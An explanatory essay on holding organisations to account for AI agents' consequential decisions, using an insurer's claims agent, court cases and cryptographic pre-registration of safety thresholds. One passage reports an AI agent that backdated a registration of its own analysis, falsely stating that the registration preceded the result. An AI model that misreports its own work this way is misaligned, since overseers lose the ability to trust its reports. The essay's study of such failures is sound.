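# Holding AI agents' decisions to account: advance safety thresholds, oversight of auditors, and appeals against automated denials

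## What it takes to hold someone to account for an AI agent's decision

Holding AI agents' decisions to account means getting the organisations that build and use the agents to explain what they decide about people, and to bear the consequences when a decision is wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as databases or email, with limited human supervision. Accountability matters most for consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's access to care, credit, work, housing, education, insurance or public benefits. Three practices are relevant. Before testing a system, an organisation can set a safety threshold in a form that outsiders can check. The threshold is a measurable limit that determines whether the system may go into use. Public bodies can oversee the auditors who vouch for the system. And people the system refuses can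 have a way to challenge the refusal.

"AI system" is a broader term than "AI agent". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation: roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that returns a credit score fits that definition but isn't an agent, because it does one thing on request and then stops. An agent deciding a loan application might pull the applicant's bank records, query a fraud database, write to an employer and send the refusal itself.

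The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions. Often more than two companies are involved, because a developer may build its product on another company's general-purpose model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, point out that such a developer may have to answer for the product's failures despite having little control over the underlying technology.

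Hiring gives some idea of how far automation had gone by 2026. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a survey by the careers company MyPerfectResume in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions, and half said their tools automatically reject up to 50% of applications before any human review. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact figures. Many of the tools are also simpler than agents. They compare a résumé with a job posting, or rank applicants for a recruiter. But when a tool rejects someone without human review, the question of who must answer for the decision is the same as it would be for an agent.

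### An insurer's agent

Suppose a health insurer buys an agent from a software company to approve or deny requests for treatment. A doctor asks for twenty days of inpatient rehabilitation for a patient recovering from a stroke. The agent reads the request, retrieves the hospital records, looks up the insurer's rule on rehabilitation, and checks the records against the rule. It denies the request, and the patient receives a letter with the words "not medically necessary". But the agent had failed to retrieve a physiotherapist's note that satisfied the rule.

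The software company is the developer here, and the insurer is the deployer. The refusal is an automated denial. It would still be one if an employee had clicked "confirm" after reading only the agent's summary, because the term also covers a refusal by a person who relies mainly on a system's output.

### Actors and forums

The most useful definition of accountability here comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In earlier work, Bovens (2005) allows the actor to be an individual or an agency, so the definition covers an insurance company as well as a civil servant.

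Every part of the definition is needed. An insurer that issues a statement about the stroke patient but takes no questions has not answered to any forum. If a patients' committee can question the insurer but the insurer cannot face any consequences, it can carry on as before. The word "may" also matters, because a forum that hears the explanation, finds it good and imposes nothing has still held the insurer to account.

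Bovens deliberately keeps the definition of accountability narrow. The word is used much more broadly in everyday politics. *New Forms of Accountability and EU Governance* gives the example of the European Commission, which used it loosely to mean clarity, transparency, responsibility and even participation. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. The stroke patient needs the mechanism, because an insurer might be conscientious and open, and so have the virtue, while no one outside it has the power to call it to account.

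Accountability differs from transparency, legal liability and blame. Transparency means that information is available. An insurer that publishes its agent's denial rate is transparent, but publication achieves little if the rate doubles and no one can require the insurer to explain why. A regulator can also question an insurer closely in private, which is accountability with hardly any transparency. Legal liability is a duty in law to compensate someone or suffer a penalty. It is one of the consequences an actor may face, with a court as the forum, but a company can pay a settlement without admitting anything or telling the patient what went wrong. Blame requires no forum. A newspaper can blame the employee who clicked "confirm" on the stroke patient's denial without asking who assigned that employee to confirm three hundred denials a day.

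Bovens's definition also presupposes that a forum has a record from which to establish facts and a standard by which to judge them. Both are easy to take for granted when the actor is a person. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as formulating and applying standards for judging conduct.

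A forum can partly make up for an incomplete file by questioning the human caseworker. It cannot rely on this with an AI agent, because an agent asked later for its reasons generates new text, which may not match what happened at the time. The forum therefore depends on a decision record, meaning the stored inputs, system version, rules, tool results and output from which someone else can reconstruct the decision. In the stroke case, the record would show that the agent never retrieved the physiotherapist's note. Without it, the insurer and the patient's doctor might never settle what information the agent had used.

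Olsen's account includes formulating standards, and forums often do this while judging. For example, a court works out what it expects of a company when it decides whether the company took "reasonable care". This is tolerable because the forum sets the standard. It is much less tolerable for the actor to set its own standard after seeing how it performed.

### Which organisation has to answer

An AI agent cannot be the actor held to account, because it has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose. Its developer can retrain it and its deployer can switch it off, but the companies bear the cost. So some organisation has to answer for what the agent did, and organisations have tried to avoid that role.

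The best-known attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, was booking a flight with Air Canada. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but staff later told Moffatt that this was not allowed. Moffatt claimed the difference of $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*.

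Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission" (quoted by the law firm Lerners). Applying the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, negligently made an untrue or misleading statement through the chatbot, and caused him a loss because he relied on it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages.

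The ruling of February 2024 has become a standard reference, though people perhaps rely on it too heavily. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. The case also concerned a chatbot that gave out information rather than deciding anyone's claim. Still, the tribunal was surely right on the narrow point that a deployer cannot shift responsibility to its own software. The case left open who is responsible when the deployer bought the software from another company and each can blame the other.

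*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California that was still running in late 2026, concerns whether a software vendor can be held liable for discrimination in hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that the anti-discrimination statutes did not cover it because it was a software vendor.

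The word "agent" has an older meaning in law: a person or company that acts on another's behalf. American anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a company can be such an agent when an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. The agent in this sense is Workday the company, not its software. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating to an automated system from delegating to a human, and reasoned that such a distinction would let employers escape the law by handing hiring to third-party tools.

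At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it have no idea. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. On Workday's reading, it seemed that nobody would be liable, and Lin held that the agency theory exists to close this gap. Lin also gave an example that the theory doesn't cover. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in determining whom to hire.

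The order decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. The case has since grown without reaching the merits. In May 2025 the court conditionally certified a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under that law a company in Workday's position answers directly for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are also liable.

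In its latest answer, on 10 November 2026, Workday opposed certification of wider classes and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject and that each customer switches on and configures the features, so a court could judge agency only job by job. It adds that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

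These are one side's arguments, but they show how much depends on the record. Three years into the lawsuit, the parties still dispute whether the software assessed particular applicants at all. The delegation test itself seems sound and is easy to apply to the insurer, though *Mobley* concerns employment law and would not bind a court in an insurance case. The insurer owes the patient a proper decision and has to answer for the denial. The software company should also answer for it to the extent that the insurer delegated the decision to it, and less if its product only displayed records to a nurse who then decided.

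### Where the insurer's arrangements break down

Naming the right organisation is not enough if the standard, the check on it or the process for challenging decisions is defective. Suppose the insurer had tested its agent on 1,000 old requests that a panel of doctors judged worthy of approval, and the agent denied 38 of them (3.8%). Before the trial, the managers had discussed allowing 2% wrongful denials. Afterwards, they write a limit of 4% into company policy and announce that the agent has met its safety threshold. The figures in the announcement are true, and a regulator who checks a year later will find that the agent's record meets the standard, because the managers chose the standard to fit the record. Pre-registration would guard against this by recording the test, the threshold and the action each result would lead to, with a verifiable date, before anyone knows the results.

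The insurer also has a certificate from an auditor, and the certificate's value depends on what the auditor did. An evaluation is a test, such as the trial on 1,000 requests, and it may supply evidence for an audit. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Kim and colleagues use "assurance", a term they borrow from accounting, for something broader. In their usage, an audit looks mainly at a system's outcomes, usually after deployment and to find faults, while assurance also covers the processes behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. That wider meaning suits the insurer's case better, because a bad pass mark is a fault in the company's process that a good auditor ought to catch.

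This auditor did not. The insurer chose the firm, paid it and selected the sample of cases. The firm tested how well the underlying model read medical text but not whether the agent retrieved the right documents, so the test did not cover the missing physiotherapist's note. Such a gap would not be unusual. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. An auditor's independence from the organisation it audits would not by itself supply the missing test, but an auditor with less to lose might have insisted on one.

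The patient has a letter that names no rule and no missing document. The insurer's telephone staff can see only the agent's summary and have no authority to reverse the decision. The patient therefore lacks contestation, the chance to challenge whether the decision was correct before someone able to change it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a low error rate does not make up for this, because people who live under a decision-maker's power also ask whether it follows rules they recognise, gives reasons they can follow and offers a credible second look. Challenges also have a practical use, because they can reveal errors the insurer would otherwise miss. The insurer knows of 38 wrongful denials because doctors had reviewed those old requests. Nobody has reviewed the stroke patient's request, and unless the patient can get someone to look at it again, the insurer will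 go on counting the denial as correct.

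## What it means to register a safety threshold in advance

The insurer's managers could replace a 2% limit on wrongful denials with a 4% one because nobody outside the company had a copy of the original. Registering the limit in advance prevents this, but an insurer committed to "below 2%" can still pick easier cases, count errors differently or rerun the test. A registration therefore has to specify nine things.

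| Field | What the insurer might register | What it could do if the field were blank |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.1 of the agent, with its model, prompts, search tools and rulebook | Test one version and deploy another |
| Population | Last year's treatment requests that a panel of doctors judged worthy of approval | Test on routine requests only |
| Metric | Share of those requests that the agent denies | Report overall accuracy instead |
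| Threshold | Below 2%, with 95% confidence | Raise the limit to 4% |
| Sample size | 149 requests drawn at random | Test too few to reveal a problem |
| Stopping rule | One run through all 149 | Repeat the test until the agent passes |
| Exclusions | Only files that the panel found unreadable before the test | Discard failures as untypical |
| Action on failure | No deployment until a changed version passes a newly registered test | Deploy anyway and promise to monitor |
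| Who may amend | The medical director, before the test, with a dated reason sent to the regulator | Let managers rewrite the plan halfway through |

An agent's version includes its prompts, tools and rules as well as its underlying model, because changing any of them can alter which documents the agent retrieves. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal reviewers ask whether researchers shared their model and prompt specifications in advance and how many configurations they tried.

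The choice of metric can completely hide a failure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app whose maker claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Similarly, an insurer reporting overall accuracy could hide its wrongful denials among thousands of routine approvals.

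A registration has to allow for changes to the plan. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of AI prediction systems, logged 147 amendments, each with a verification record. This is scrupulous, but an outsider would have to read a long log to learn how much of the original plan survived. The registration date also has to be verifiable. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent carried out a series of studies under a human author's direction. One analysis was registered a day after the agent had computed the result, in a document that said the registration came first. The paper discloses this and withdraws the document. A timestamp from an independent repository, or a cryptographic commitment, would have exposed the false date without relying on anyone to disclose it.

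A registered threshold is easy to confuse with weaker statements. "We aim to keep wrongful denials below 2%" is a target, which an insurer can miss without having to do anything. A benchmark score reports how a system did on a standard test without setting a minimum acceptable score. "We will never deploy an unsafe agent" is a general promise that names an action but no measurement that would trigger it. AI developers' published safety frameworks can contain all of these.

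A registered threshold also differs from ordinary scientific pre-registration in that it specifies in advance what happens on failure. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. The evaluators state their goals, success criteria, methods and analysis plan, file these in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, and explain any deviations in the final report. But they decide on next steps, including deployment, only in the last phase, after seeing the results. That suits research, where the aim is to learn something, but for a safety threshold it leaves the most important decision open. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes settling it in advance with thresholds that automatically determine whether a new version goes forward or rolls back.

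### The evidence from clinical trials

Pre-registration has been used longest in medicine, where drug developers had reasons to publicise good results and hide bad ones. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare a trial's primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

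The suggested explanation is that researchers had previously measured many outcomes and reported whichever looked best. Kaplan and Irvin found some support for this. Twelve of the 25 registered trials had a significant positive result on another cardiovascular measure, which their researchers might once have presented as the main finding.

But the comparison does not show that registration caused the drop. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary cardiac care had improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment adds any benefit, and the Institute had become much more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a shift away from placebo comparisons (60% of trials before, 64% after), but they say that their design does not allow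 causal inferences. Their list of trials also shows that 12 of the later 25 were first funded before 1997, when the registry did not yet exist in law, so the researchers can only have registered those trials partway through.

Studies in other fields found less dramatic effects. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, and suggested that sponsors may have registered their most promising trials early. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that pre-registered studies were no less likely to report positive results than other studies, though they had larger samples and more often included a sample-size calculation. Registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data, have better results. According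 to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, they tend to show fewer positive findings, and researchers comparing them with standard papers rated their methods as more rigorous. Having someone outside the team examine the plan while it can still change seems to matter more than filing it, which probably does little by itself.

AI evaluators are still working out their standards. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, an initiative that follows a pre-registered protocol and uses the Delphi method, in which experts give their views over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) contributed a systematic review of evaluation practices to a Delphi exercise on consensus standards that was under way in June. Such an exercise can establish what evaluators consider good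 practice, but not whether pre-registration makes deployed systems safer.

### Testing the insurer's agent

The insurer's registration sets a sample of 149 requests that deserve approval. This is the smallest sample in which finding no wrongful denials lets the insurer state, with 95% confidence, that the agent wrongly denies less than 2% of such requests. If the agent wrongly denies a share *p* of them, the chance that it approves *n* random ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2%, that chance is 0.98¹⁴⁸ = 5.03% for 148 requests and 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 4.93% for 149, which is below the 5% limit that 95% confidence requires.

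The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that an agent that has passed is 95% likely to be safe. An agent with a true rate of 3.8%, the rate in the insurer's original trial, would pass about three times in a thousand.

Suppose the insurer runs ten independent tests, each with 149 fresh requests, and reports only the best. An agent with a true wrongful-denial rate of 2% fails all ten with probability (1 − 0.0493)¹⁰, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run. The published report would then show 149 requests and no wrongful denials, just as an honest report would. A reader could tell them apart only with a stopping rule and a record of every test.

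Requiring no wrongful denials in 149 deserving requests keeps the sample small, but a good agent that wrongly denies only 1% of such requests would pass just 22% of the time. With a sample of 1,000, the insurer could allow up to twelve wrongful denials and keep the same 95% confidence, and the 1% agent would then pass about 79% of the time. The original trial, with 38 wrongful denials in 1,000, would fail by a wide margin. Either design is defensible, but the insurer has to choose one before it sees the results.

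The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the doctors' judgements are correct, and it covers only the average rate of wrongful denials. Suppose stroke rehabilitation makes up 5% of deserving requests, and the agent wrongly denies a fifth of those but no others. Its overall rate is 1%, well within the limit. A random sample of 149 would contain only about seven or eight stroke patients. If the insurer wants to show that the agent is safe for stroke patients, it has to register a separate threshold and draw 149 stroke cases.

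### The argument for fixing the threshold first, and its limits

The insurer wants to deploy its agent, so it has an incentive to choose a limit the agent would meet, and once it has seen the results it knows which limits those are. Even honest managers who see 3.8% may persuade themselves that 4% was reasonable all along.

It then assumes that the insurer can choose how its agent is tested. Reasonable people could defend a limit of 1%, 2% or 4%, several ways of counting a denial, and several rules for leaving out unusual files. With enough combinations, an insurer can usually find one under which its agent passes. The heart trials support this assumption better than they support the benefits of registration, since almost half of the registered trials had a favourable result on at least one outcome.

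An outsider who sees only the final standard cannot tell whether the insurer chose it for good reasons or because the agent met it. If the insurer set the standard before knowing the results, it cannot have tailored the standard to them, so a pass is evidence about the agent. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the insurer did not know the results. An insurer could run the test privately, see a result of 3.8%, and then register a 4% limit. The registration would be complete, but it would not show that the limit was chosen independently of the result.

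Safety thresholds are open to the objection that they are arbitrary, since nothing happens at 2% that doesn't happen at 2.1%. That seems to me a reason to fix them in advance, because a number with no natural justification is the easiest kind to move. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that even human performance, the obvious standard, leaves open whether the system should match the average professional or the best one, and on every measure or only some. A fixed limit could also leave patients worse off if it keeps out an agent that wrongly denies 3% of deserving requests when the insurer's human reviewers wrongly deny 5%. The insurer could avoid this by registering a comparison with its reviewers instead of an absolute limit.

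Thresholds also go out of date because medical guidelines change and so do agents, sometimes every few weeks. A registration can allow for this if amendments apply only to future tests and each new version of an agent gets its own test. However, repeated testing costs money and may delay an improvement.

A more serious problem is that the threshold may be too lenient. An insurer could register a limit of 10%, test its agent impeccably and deploy it. Pre-registration would let critics see and challenge that specific limit before deployment, but it gives no reason to think 10% is acceptable. For that, someone other than the insurer must have a say in setting the limit.

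### Who should choose the acceptable failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certification process. In Stage One, a public authority, rather than the developer, sets the maximum acceptable failure rate, δ. The authority and the developer, who knows the system, together set ε, the range of inputs over which the system must behave reliably. In Stage Two, a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system receives a certificate only if that bound is no higher than δ. Anyone can later repeat the test against the same δ and ε to check whether the certificate holds.

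The stages are separate because they involve different kinds of question. Statistics can show whether an agent wrongly denies fewer than 2% of deserving requests, but whether 2% is tolerable depends on how much harm patients should bear in return for faster or cheaper decisions. Levy and Perl compare the choice with a speed limit, which reflects a number of accidents that society accepts for the sake of mobility, and with aviation, where experts settled on a failure probability of one in a billion per hour for critical functions. They want regulators to hold public deliberations on each category of high-risk AI, and say that no major jurisdiction has yet done so.

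Their statistical test is less convincing than their division of labour. The tool, RoMA, starts from an input that the system classifies correctly, makes many small random changes to it, and estimates how often the answer would become wrong. A companion tool averages the estimates over many inputs and adds a margin of error. The insurer could use this to find out whether rewording a request can turn an approval into a denial, but not whether the agent had failed to retrieve a physiotherapist's note. The method also assumes that the system's confidence scores follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores often don't when the changes are typing errors in text given to a language model.

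The margin of error also increases the number of cases needed. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that is cautious because it makes few assumptions. For the insurer's 2% limit, it would require 3,745 clean cases instead of 149. The paper's worked example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, which would require more than two quintillion samples under the same formula. The example illustrates the procedure and does not certify an actual system.

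An authority could still choose δ, since Stage Two could use the 149-case test instead. But it may not be able to choose sensibly for so many uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across the range of high-risk systems. They suggest that a tool that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might acceptably do worse. Their argument is compatible with having an authority choose δ if each value applies to a narrow enough category of uses. For example, an insurance regulator could set a maximum for wrongful denials of inpatient rehabilitation, after hearing from patients and doctors as well as insurers, and let each insurer register a stricter one. A single figure for "AI in insurance" would probably be too lax for some decisions and needlessly strict for others.

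### Advance thresholds in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring advance thresholds. Article 9(8) requires providers, the Act's term for developers that put a system on the market, to test high-risk systems before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, according to the text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

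That covers two of the nine fields. The paragraph sets no number and does not require the provider to publish the threshold or file a dated copy with anyone. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that in most cases providers assess their own compliance, supported by technical documentation. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, but it will probably cover how to choose and document a threshold without setting its value. A provider could therefore comply with a lenient threshold, and one that wrote its threshold after the test might be hard to catch.

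The rule does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the wording of Article 9(8) unchanged, but lets the European Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 to certain AI systems in products where existing product-safety law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements.

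The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses advance criteria for medical AI that manufacturers expect to keep updating. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them and what criteria they must meet, and assesses their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then release a change that follows the plan without another submission.

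The FDA reviews the criteria beforehand and keeps the plan, so a manufacturer cannot quietly loosen them after a disappointing test. An insurance regulator could use the same arrangement for claims agents. The regulator might let the insurer correct the wording of its denial letters without retesting, but require a new 149-case test whenever the insurer changes the model or the way the agent retrieves records.

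## How an outsider can check that the threshold came first

Unlike the FDA, a patient or a journalist has no copy of a company's criteria from before the test. To convince them, the insurer needs evidence that it set the 2% limit before it ran the test. Dating the limit is easier than dating the test. A document reliably dated 1 March shows that the limit existed by then, but the insurer could have run the test in February. An outsider therefore also needs evidence that the test started after 1 March.

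### Four ways to date a threshold

Two of the four methods below use a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file.

| Method | Who can read the limit before the test | Whom an outsider has to trust about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Everyone | The registry's operator |
| Confidential deposit | The regulator or auditor who receives it | The same regulator or auditor |
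| Published hash with a trusted timestamp | Nobody outside the company | The timestamping service |
| Append-only log of hashes | Nobody outside the company | No single party, if several outsiders keep checking the log |

Only a registry or a deposit lets someone object, before the test is run, that a limit is vague or lenient. But a public registration may reveal details that a company wants to keep from competitors, such as the agent's tools and rulebook. A deposit avoids this, but the public then has to trust the recipient about what it received and when. That is uncomfortable if the recipient is an auditor whom the insurer pays.

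Append-only logs come from web security. Browsers use certificates to tell a bank's website from an imitation, and the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that should not exist. The log's operator combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single root hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root, and the operator can prove that today's log contains everything that was in yesterday's. Someone with a signed receipt for an entry can demand proof that the log includes it, and failure to supply that proof shows that the operator has not kept the log properly. In an earlier draft, Laurie notes that people can also compare roots to check whether the operator is showing them different logs.

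None of this works unless people do the checking. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a newer standard that extends such logs to signed statements in supply chains generally, so it would suit a company's signed registration better than a system for website certificates would.

### Hashes, salts and timestamps

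A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing "2%" to "4%" in the file gives a different one. The insurer can publish the string before the test and keep the file secret until afterwards. Publishing the string is called a commitment, and releasing the file is called opening it. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that nobody can open it to two different contents.

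A plain hash doesn't hide text that is easy to guess. If a competitor suspects that the file reads "wrongful denials below" some percentage, it can hash that phrase with every plausible number and look for a match. The insurer prevents this by adding a salt, a long random number, to the file before hashing it. The competitor would then have to guess the salt too, which is practically impossible. The insurer reveals the salt when it opens the commitment.

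Whether a hash binds an insurer to its threshold depends on the hash function. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) hashed every threshold before data collection and reported that all three of its first-stage tests failed, which is the candour that pre-registration is meant to produce. But it used MD5, an old function for which people can now construct two different files with the same hash. An insurer could exploit this by preparing a 2% file and a 4% file with the same hash and later revealing whichever it preferred. A current function such as SHA-256 avoids the problem.

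To date a hash, the insurer can send it to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. Under the standard *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), this signed token shows that the file existed before the stated time. The service never sees the file, and the standard forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length. A timestamp is therefore equally valid whether the limit is 10% or 2%, and it cannot show that the limit is sensible or that the test measures the right thing.

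A company's own dates are weaker evidence. The AI developer Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for software vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found. None of the ledger's 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 was a safety threshold, but a threshold could be committed the same way. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and, as the company discloses, can be earlier than the date it computed the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* gives a method for checking entries that includes no salt. This probably matters little for a long technical description, but it would matter a great deal for a single percentage.

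Researchers often rely on git, a system that records successive versions of files. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that tampering with its registered criteria would be visible in the git history. Anyone who already has a copy could detect tampering, but the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history and choose the dates it shows.

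### One registration from start to finish

The insurer's registration would go through six steps:

1. **Write the rule.** The insurer puts the 2% limit, the 149 cases and the other registered fields in a file. It adds the code that will count wrongful denials, which settles in advance whether approving ten of the twenty requested days counts as one.
2. **Commit to it.** It adds a salt, hashes the file, obtains a timestamp and enters the hash in a public log under its own name. It also gives the regulator a confidential copy.
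3. **Fix the system version.** It hashes the model, prompts, search tools and rulebook of version 3.1, and commits to those hashes too.
4. **Run the test.** A separate body that holds the test cases draws 149 of them and releases them only now. The agent's results go into a record that includes the hashes of the rule and the system.
5. **Open the commitment.** The insurer publishes the file and the salt.
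6. **Compare.** An outsider recomputes the hash, checks it against the log, and confirms that the timestamp is earlier than the release of the cases and that the tested version is the registered one. Then the outsider compares the number of wrongful denials with the limit.

Releasing the test cases only after the threshold is set provides the rest of the evidence an outsider needs, because the insurer cannot have run the test before it had the cases.

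Fixing the version is harder when the insurer rents its model from another company and cannot hash it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*. The provider of one model supplied no identifier for its exact weights, so they could record only the service's name and address and the dates they used it.

Researchers have automated parts of this sequence. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one experiment started 18 seconds after its rules were committed, and its record contains the identifier of that version of the rules. The paper also discloses that the rules for an earlier run were drafted while the run was under way, though before anyone had read its results. The software behind *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) won't start an experiment if the registered protocol has changed. In *Readable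 Is Not Steerable* (2026), similar software kept some of the test sets sealed until the registration was in place, and each test set was opened only once. These safeguards help honest researchers stick to their original rules, but they would not stop a dishonest company, which could change the software.

### How a company could still cheat

Even with timestamps, the insurer could commit to ten limits, from 1% to 10%, and open only the strictest one that its agent meets. Each commitment would be genuine, and an outsider couldn't count them because tokens under the timestamping standard do not identify who requested them. A numbered registry solves this if each company has to register under its own name and open every entry by a deadline. Anthropic's ledger partly works this way, since a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date, and an edited finding gets a new entry. A registry of thresholds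 would also have to require companies to open withdrawn entries, and the regulator would have to ignore commitments made anywhere else.

The insurer might instead register one limit and abandon any run that goes badly. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading AI developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. An error budget limits the total chance that a bad agent passes, however many times the insurer tries. If the regulator allows a 5% chance in total and the insurer wants up to five attempts, each attempt gets 1%. Passing then requires 228 cases without a wrongful denial, compared with 149 for a single attempt at 5%.

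Every attempt uses up its share once it starts, even if the insurer abandons it. The body that holds the cases knows when an attempt starts because the insurer has to ask for them. The drawback is that doctors may have to review 1,140 deserving requests.

Vague wording is a more common problem, and hashing doesn't prevent it, because a hash only shows whether the text has changed. A registry can reject blank fields, and scoring code removes some ambiguity, but a person still has to check the registration for vague wording. The physics-literacy study has a good rule for mistakes found later. The original file stays unchanged and still applies to the experiments run under it. An insurer that found a flaw could likewise register a correction for its next test and still report the old result under the old rule.

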